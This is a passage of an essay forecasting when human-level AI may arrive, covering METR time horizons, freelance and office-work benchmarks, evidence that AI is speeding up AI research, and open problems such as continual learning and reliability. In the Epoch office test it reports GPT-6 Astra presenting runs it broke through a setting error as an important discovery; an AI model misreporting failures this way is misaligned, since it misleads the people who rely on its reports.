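By the spring of 2026 the models were nearly too capable for METR's test to measure. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the others would take. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reported in Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In May METR began warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

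METR has since added longer and harder tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which is a little slower than the published rate. The figures come from different sets of tasks, so they needn't agree exactly, but the difference gives some idea of how precise they are.

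If the horizon keeps doubling every $d$ months, it will reach $T$ hours after

$$d \times \log_2\frac{T}{27}$$

months. A work-month is about 167 hours and a work-year about 2,000. The table also includes a 40-year career, and counts from November 2026.

| Task length | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months (late summer 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
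| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| Career (80,000 hours) | 11.5 | 42 months (spring 2030) | 81 months (summer 2033) |

The forecast date depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One bias that could change it remains untested, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people.

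Whether 3.6 months or 7 is the better guess depends on why progress sped up. Developers have been raising the share of their compute that they use for reinforcement learning. That share started small, and it can't keep growing once it is most of the total. Progress should slow again if this caused the speed-up, but it might get even faster if AI is already helping to improve AI.

### Why a work-year is not a date for human-level AI

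Even if the trend continued exactly, the forecast of autumn 2028 would apply to only one kind of work. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and most are about software. METR found similar growth in other fields but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in some field is a hundredth of the horizon in software and grows at the same rate, that field is 6.6 doublings behind, which is two years at the current rate and nearly four at the old one.

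In some fields, time horizons may not work as a measure at all. Nguyen and Fithian describe two studies, one of video understanding and one of a broad range of economically relevant tasks, in which the time people needed for a task poorly predicted whether an AI would succeed at it. A model has no meaningful horizon in a field where it fails five-minute tasks and passes five-hour ones.

They also find a problem within software. Using METR's 228 earlier tasks, they estimated how hard each one was for AI and compared this with how long it took people. Tasks that took people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both increases are tenfold. Outside this flat region, the relation was close to a straight line, which supports the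 method. But nobody has data on tasks that take people a year. These might be much harder than the line implies, perhaps because they require noticing a mistake in a plan made months earlier. Or they might be barely harder than month-long tasks for a model that keeps good notes.

The horizon is also measured in a newcomer's hours. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and somebody who already knew the code might need much less time. A 27-hour horizon is therefore shorter in an experienced employee's hours.

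The date also depends on which row of the table counts as human level. Few people work alone for a year on written instructions. They get advice, change the goal and drop what isn't working. One forecaster could reasonably say that a model with a work-month horizon can do nearly any desk job, since managers split jobs into pieces at least that small, while another could insist on a horizon closer to the length of a career. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds eight months at the current rate, if the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% one. METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% success, the reliability many employers would want, because measuring it would take a very large number of short tasks.

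### Tasks that need judgment

METR included some open-ended tasks in its November update. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

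AI models are getting better at judgment tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But there are too few judgment tasks to calculate a doubling time. Faisal also notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates, which was already a weakness of the long tasks.

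The investor Ramez Naam thinks METR's figures greatly overstate what AI does at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. Naam calculates that AI completes 80% of real tasks up to only about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's scale are roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

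A gap that large is hard to explain away entirely, but the comparison has weak points. Naam converted the longer estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so they aren't METR's own measurements. Employees also choose what to give an AI, and if they try harder tasks as the models improve, or ask for things nobody could do, the measured horizon will rise more slowly than the models' ability. Naam's figures are probably a better guide to how much work a company can hand over today, while METR's are probably better for judging how fast the models are changing.

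A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. The delay would be that modest if performance on real work were improving at the same rate. But Naam finds that the gap has been widening, so it could take much longer to close.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is closer to paid work. It uses finished work bought from freelancers in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and video. Each of the 240 projects includes a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took more than 100 hours.

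An AI agent gets the same brief and files. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. They do this by hand because the researchers found checklists unreliable. A design could meet every item and still look amateurish. Separate evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train on them.

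In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each completed about 21%.

In 13 months, the odds of success rose from about 1:39 to about 7:10, a 27-fold increase. Another increase of the same size would bring the score to 95% by the end of 2027. But two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the remaining projects are presumably harder.

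The score is also lower than we would expect from METR's horizon. If freelance projects were like METR's tasks, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete more than half of a set with a median length of 11.5 hours. The best published score is 41%, and the next best is half that. This supports the view that AI does worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

For practical reasons, Mazeika and colleagues' index excludes physical jobs, jobs that involve dealing with other people, and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. It covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the platform the researchers mostly used. The professionals supplied each brief after doing the job, so it contains everything needed, whereas real clients often leave things out or change their minds. Even a score of 100% on the index therefore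 wouldn't amount to HLMI. Some exclusions, however, make the index harder for AI. Much back-end programming, which models do well, is missing because the evaluators couldn't easily judge it on a web page.

### An office tries to automate itself

Epoch AI tested models on work its employees do, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI marked their work by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

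Epoch AI would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. Both models would therefore have scored about zero by the standard of the Remote Labor Index, which counts only finished jobs. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style to follow, but it drew a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one.

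A score of 65% doesn't mean that models are 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easy requirements first. But models could also become usable quickly as the score rises. If a task has ten requirements and the work is usable only when it meets all of them, a model that meets each one independently 65% of the time produces usable work about 1% of the time. At 95%, it does so 60% of the time.

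The test covers one small organisation that studies AI, so it can't represent office work in general. Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably most of the time, and now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI can already do keeps the test useful but hides some of the progress. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a newer run in which none of six models met the standard for employees.

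### Inputs, results and feedback

One of Levin and Maas's six signs is a measured relationship between inputs and results. AI clearly has one for loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A government that wanted to train a model with 500 times the compute of Grok 3 could estimate its loss beforehand.

The relation is much weaker for what the model could then do. METR's trend shows how the horizon has grown over time, not how it grows with money or compute. A doubling time of 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, while the compute used for the largest models has been growing about fourfold. The growth in the horizon can't be attributed to compute alone, because algorithms, training tasks and agent software improved in the same years. METR's chart therefore doesn't show how much of the trend would continue if spending stopped growing. There isn't yet a trend to extend for work that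 needs judgment. AI developers still have much better evidence than the planners of 1983, who had no data on how driving improved with the number of rules.

Programming and mathematics have fast feedback, another of the signs, because a computer can mark thousands of attempts in minutes. Epoch AI found that progress has sped up on three measures, with the acceleration concentrated in these two fields, and warns that work that is harder to check may not have had the same speed-up. Developers could get faster feedback in other fields by using models as judges if the models judge well enough, but METR's philosophical arguments suggest that they don't yet.

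Feedback also gets slower as tasks get longer. To time two people on each of 50 tasks that take a work-year, METR would need 100 person-years. An AI company could easily afford the $20 million this would cost at $100 an hour, but it would still have to wait a year for the results. At the current doubling time, the horizon would have grown tenfold by then.

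## Is AI shortening the path by doing AI research?

AI companies now use their own models for much of the work of building the next ones. If this speeds up research, better models arrive sooner and speed it up further. I. J. Good made this argument in 1965, reasoning that an ultraintelligent machine would also be better than people at designing machines. Weaker AI might start the same process, and human-level AI would then arrive earlier than the dates extrapolated from past trends.

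### What could choke the feedback

Whether the process speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose that each time researchers double the efficiency of their training methods, the resulting AI does twice as much research per month. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it takes 1.5/2, or 75%, as long, so the waits shrink from 12 months to 9 and then to just under 7. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the waits grow from 12 months to 18 and then to 27.

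Research also needs computing power, because somebody has to test each idea by training models with it. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for the speed of research:

$$S = L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is how much faster the researchers work and $C$ is how much more computing they have. Twice as much labour on the same chips makes research only 1.46 times as fast. The doubling that needed 1.5 times as much work would then take slightly more than 12 months instead of 9, and the process would no longer speed up. But companies keep adding chips, and Kwa estimates that the amount triples each year, which by itself makes research 1.6 times as fast each year.

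A researcher with good judgement about what to try, which forecasters call research taste, gets more out of the same chips. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote, in a passage Kwa quotes, that AI's help was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". That may be changing. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, though only on tasks whose results the testers could check.

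A better training method also does little for research until the company has trained a new model with it. The largest training runs take three to four months, according to outside estimates cited in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Even if AI agents found a year's worth of improvements in a week, the company would have to wait that long for a full-sized model that used them all.

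Training data could run short as well. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that somebody can score, and better algorithms don't supply them. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, assumes in its forecasting model that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, suspects that this assumption makes its dates a little too early.

### A forecast from three numbers

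The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model divides the future of AI research into three stages, in which AI first takes over coding, then the choice of experiments, and finally improves with little human help. The group runs the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges its members consider plausible, which gives a spread of dates.

The first milestone is the Automated Coder, AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose between them. A later one is the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company would prefer this AI working alone to a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

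In August 2026 the group added a much simpler way to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up programmers' work. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the gain is the uplift minus 1, and the calculation assumes that this gain doubles at a steady rate. If the uplift is $U_0$ today, the gain doubles every $d$ months and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of $U_1$, the wait in months is

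$$t = d \times \log_2\frac{U_1 - 1}{U_0 - 1}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. With these inputs, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. The table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

| Inputs | Doublings | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
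| Kokotajlo's estimates | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift today 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Uplift today 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift today 4 | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 10 months | 4.25 | 42 months | Early 2030 |
| Threshold 10 | 3.2 | 16 months | December 2027 |
| Threshold 32 | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |

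The threshold affects the date least. Doubling the threshold or halving today's gain adds about five months, while a doubling time twice as long adds 21 months. But estimates of today's gain run from 0.04 to 3, a 75-fold range, so in practice today's gain affects the date about as much as the doubling time does.

### How much faster programmers work

Programmers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers would do with AI and which without. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. A later METR study, with newer models, found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks this is too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that sometimes didn't let them use it.

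METR has since surveyed people instead, and published the results in May (METR 2026). Respondents' median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. They put the change in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. If coding uplift had grown at that rate, the gain would have doubled about every seven months, and Kokotajlo's calculation would give early 2029. But respondents expected much slower growth over the next year, to only 2.5 times by March 2027.

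Anthropic's employees report larger gains. Their estimates of coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain over 1x doubled every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the latest model was above the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. If employees always reported three times the true gain, the doubling time would still be correct, but it would be too short if their exaggeration had grown.

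Counting code avoids the problem of self-report but can overstate gains in productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up nothing else. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher $8^{0.5}$, or 2.8, times as productive, and by Greenblatt's rule research as a whole goes 1.8 times as fast. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the researcher is only 2 times as productive. Kwa settles on about 2.5 times, and says that others at METR disagree.

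### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

Productivity matters here only if it leads to better models sooner. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, including benchmark scores.

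METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave a ratio of 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible.

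Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders can therefore partly check the benchmark trend, but they have to take the 80% figure on trust. That matters because a company's models can improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But METR reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

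Anthropic's estimates have risen too. In April 2026 it said AI was "well short" of doubling the company's pace of progress. In August it said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

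To double the overall pace of AI progress, AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve partly because companies train them with more compute, and AI help for researchers doesn't make chips arrive sooner. If larger training runs supplied between a third and a half of past progress, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers' labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or roughly 6 to 9 times. Cotra allows for a range of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to about 10 because researchers find the easiest improvements first.

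Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But it is well above Kwa's 2.5 for the second quarter. The gain would have had to double about every two months to get from 2.5 to 10 by October. The staff surveys did show growth that fast, but Kwa's estimate may also have been too low, or AI may explain less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger Nostalgebraist offers another explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models had a similar jump only in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's jump, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough, so Anthropic's jump may also have come from reasoning training, a year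 later. This fits Epoch AI's finding in April that reasoning models drove the recent acceleration across the industry. A single improvement in training would leave Anthropic's pace roughly steady at its new level, whereas feedback from AI research should keep increasing it. A year of data is too little to show which explanation is right.

The effect may also differ between laboratories. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimated in early 2026 that engineers at the leading companies worked 1.6 times as fast with AI, but that this made overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast. He guessed that the effect was much smaller at Google DeepMind because its models were worse at coding and acting as agents. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of no more than 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate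 was well above what this careful outsider had expected, which is a reason both to take it seriously and to want to see the redacted evidence.

### OpenAI's record of its losses

In November 2026 OpenAI published data on how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted text after the first stage of training. OpenAI took the text from its own code and had kept it out of the training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the old rate, the typical probability that a model gave to the right next token rose by 2% a year, and at the new rate it rises by 17%. Under standard scaling laws, progress would be expected to slow down.

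The record doesn't show what caused the change. On the LessWrong thread, gw suggests an explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years. After solving the problem around March 2026, it applied two years of accumulated human research at once and scaled up several times in quick succession on chips it already had. The timing fits this explanation. If gw is right, the loss should soon return to a slower decline, because OpenAI could use that backlog of research only once.

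Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for ability, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that loss has now broken sharply from its trend while two indexes of ability have not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. For now, the faster fall in loss is weak evidence that AI is speeding up research, and weaker evidence about when models will do jobs outside AI research.

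Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. This is a prediction about the next year, not a description of what has already happened.

### How the forecasters' dates moved

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved later and then earlier again. In *AI 2027*, AI comes close to automating all coding in early 2027 and is far better than people at every cognitive task about a year later. Lifland says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median had slipped to 2028 by the time they published in April 2025, and other team members had medians as late as the early 2030s. They kept 2027 partly because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely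 single year and partly because changing the story would have been a lot of work.

The new model of December 2025 gave later dates, mostly because it assumed AI would speed up research less before AI could do all the coding. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought these forward to mid-2028 and mid-2030. METR's task time horizon had been growing faster than the group expected, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon required of an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

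That requirement weakened the method because nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to automating all coding. In August the group therefore added forecasts based on coding uplift and AI companies' revenue, and gave most weight to uplift. Its dates moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

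METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecast much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives $2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$.) That speedup was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although most other measures had lagged behind it. All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

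Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May. But even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, so the few runs that matched may have done so for the wrong reasons. The group says it hasn't worked out why the model failed. The simple extrapolations therefore seem more trustworthy, although they too rely on the recent pace continuing.

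The forecast also depends heavily on METR's figure. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, as METR found when it included other developers, and AI is still responsible for 80% of it, AI has sped up progress by only 1.3 times, close to what Greenblatt had expected.

A deliberate slowdown is also plausible, and the group itself calls for one. Pachocki has proposed that companies commit to limits, based partly on loss, that they won't cross until they can monitor their models better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but objects that a limit on loss would miss reinforcement learning. If companies agreed on a working limit, the Superhuman AI Researcher could come years later than 2027, and the delay wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong about the technology.

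### From AI research to other work

A machine that does AI research better than any person would still not be HLMI. Lifland and colleagues expect the step to other desk work to be short. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Brendan Halstead was less sure how long the step from an Automated Coder would take, and adjusted the model to give equal weight to a maximum of two years, five years, ten years and no maximum.

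Automated AI research would lead quickly to human-level AI only if it found methods that also work where feedback is slow. AI research suits AI unusually well because a computer can measure a new model's loss or its score on a programming test soon after training. Someone who changes how a school teaches may wait years to see the effect, and more research on loss and programming tests won't shorten that wait. Automated researchers could instead look for ways for AI to learn from less experience. People show that this is possible, since a teacher can learn to teach without a hundred lifetimes of reading. Nobody knows how hard it would be to find such a method, or whether AI that is good at the kinds of research companies now measure would find it.

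Otherwise companies would need far more data from other kinds of work. They would have to persuade hospitals, law firms and builders to let AI try real jobs and to report what went wrong. A thousand agents could learn from a thousand workplaces at once, but some results would still take months to appear.

To do physical work, AI needs machines as well as algorithms. *AI 2027* places robots that build more robots in 2028, after AI has surpassed people at thinking. Real factories would need materials, permits and time to test their products, and faster research on algorithms speeds these up only indirectly.

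## Which unsolved problems could put it decades away?

Faster research will bring human-level AI sooner only if people or machines find whatever current methods lack. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, surveyed its community for a March 2025 report. In that survey, 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

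The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents, two-thirds of them academics and about a fifth students. On a separate question, 62% thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. But the question about scaling didn't include a date, so a respondent could doubt scaling and still expect the missing idea within five years. "Current approaches" was also ambiguous. Companies had only just begun to train reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, which some respondents may have counted as a current approach and others as a new one.

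According to The Decoder, the report, written by 24 researchers, also listed weaknesses in AI systems: they planned poorly over long periods, couldn't keep learning, had no structured memory of past events, and were weak at reasoning about causes and the physical world. Other researchers have similar lists but disagree about which gap matters most.

### Learning on the job

New employees usually get much better at their work during the first year. An AI agent's parameters normally stay fixed, so it begins its hundredth task for a company with the same abilities it had for the first, plus any notes it has saved. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy named learning on the job as one of several abilities that agents lack. He thought it would take about a decade to work through them all.

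The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while it works, but this can cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. A neural network uses the same parameters for many skills. Training on a week of insurance claims changes the parameters to reduce mistakes on insurance claims, even if that makes the model worse at French. Developers can mix old material into the new training data to help prevent this, but that makes every update more expensive, and they still have to test the model again before customers can trust it.

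Saving notes avoids this problem, but notes contain only what the agent noticed and could put into words. Examples don't always help either, as Claude Fable 5.1's cluttered chart in Epoch AI's office test showed.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a July conference talk published by AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that research on continual learning mostly tries to stop models from losing facts and skills. He found little work on giving AI a more useful ability that people have, which is that they can sometimes sleep on a problem and come back with a better way of thinking about it.

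AI may not have to learn the way an employee does, because when a developer retrains a model, every copy gains the new skill at once. This works only if employers share their data, and many won't. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a company called Noeri that has raised $110 million to build models that keep learning from one organisation's private data. Its researchers work on test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters while people are using it.

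### Learning from a few examples

At five tokens a second, a person would take about 560 million hours to read a training set of 10 trillion tokens. People learn to do most jobs with far less data. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He thought fixing this would take new research as well as more computing, and expected AI that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years.

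Models can already learn a task from a few examples in their instructions if it resembles something in their training. Tasks unlike anything they have seen are hard for them. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, focused on this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system gains new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Chollet also published a set of puzzles called ARC. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so the solver can't rely on memorised answers.

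Language models did badly on these puzzles for five years, until OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% in December 2024. Chollet called this a real advance but not AGI, because o3 still failed some puzzles that people find easy. His group released a harder set in March 2025. The best models scored below 10% on it at first, but by December the best score was above 50%.

Developers made these gains mostly with reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, which is evidence against the need for a new discovery. However, a model that reaches a high score after practising on huge numbers of similar puzzles hasn't learned efficiently, so by Chollet's definition the score overstates its intelligence. An employer might not care about this if the model has already been trained for the work. Inefficient learning matters most where examples are scarce, as they are for a new disease or a negotiation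 between two particular companies.

### Handling the physical world

In February 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP that making large language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. LeCun thinks AI needs a world model, which predicts how a situation will change if the machine takes a particular action. If $s_t$ is a summary of the scene now and $a_t$ is an action, the model learns a function

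$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

and the machine plans by trying out sequences of actions in the model before it moves. The summary leaves out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact motion of every leaf on a tree.

In June 2025 LeCun's group at Meta released a model of this kind, V-JEPA 2. The researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on just 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. The model could pick up unfamiliar objects in a new laboratory and put them where they belonged 65–80% of the time. Running a kitchen is much harder, but the result suggests that ordinary video can replace much of the experience a robot would otherwise need. That November, This Week in NLP (2025) noted reports that LeCun planned to leave Meta and start a company to develop world models.

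Robots need such a shortcut because their data is scarce. A thousand robots working day and night would record about 9 million hours a year, so they would need more than 60 years to match the 560 million hours it would take to read a large text collection. The comparison is rough because an hour of video contains more information than an hour of reading. Simulated practice is cheap and has worked well for walking. It works less well for cooking or folding clothes, because small errors in how the simulator handles soft materials cause robots to fail with real ones.

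Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, which shows that machines can handle a complicated physical job. But companies spent more than 15 years developing them for that one job. If each new physical job took even a fraction of that effort, HLMI could still be decades away when AI did all desk work. Clumsy robots wouldn't delay human-level AI under definitions that cover only thinking or desk work.

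### Staying reliable over long work

In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Gary Marcus argued that neural networks worked best where rough results were good enough. He wanted to combine them with symbolic methods for work where mistakes have serious consequences. Models have improved enormously since then, so progress did not stop, but his complaint about reliability has held up better.

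Narayanan, his colleague Sayash Kapoor and several co-authors have proposed measuring reliability separately from accuracy (Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, 2026). Their measures cover whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, copes with small changes in its surroundings, recognizes its own failures, and avoids lasting damage when it fails.

An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on 70% of tasks and always fail on the rest. A company could then let it do the first group without supervision. Or the agent might have a 70% chance of success on every task, in which case it would succeed five times in a row on the same task only $0.7^5$, or 17%, of the time. AI as Normal Technology reports that none of the agent benchmarks Narayanan's team examined could distinguish these two cases.

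An agent that recognises its failures can be almost as valuable as one that avoids them. Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs and gets 100 wrong. If it flags 90% of its failures and 5% of its successes for review, a person has to check 135 jobs, and only 10 of the other 865 are wrong. The error rate in the unchecked work falls from 10% to about 1%, although the agent is no better at the job.

The team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. At that pace, closing a 20-point gap would take four to eight years, and the last few points may be the hardest. The tests predate the models of autumn 2026. A company can have a second agent check the first, but this helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes. METR found that GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of tasks in one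 range.

Nobody has shown that making AI reliable requires a new discovery rather than just more training. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would change his mind if a small team built an agent that could reliably do something like plan a wedding but was too slow and expensive to sell. He said this would be "super convincing" because he didn't expect cost to be a barrier for long.

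### Having original ideas

When Narayanan gave his talk in July 2026, he thought language models were nowhere close to producing insights that connect two apparently unrelated fields, apart from a few possible exceptions in mathematics. AI produced many exceptions that autumn.

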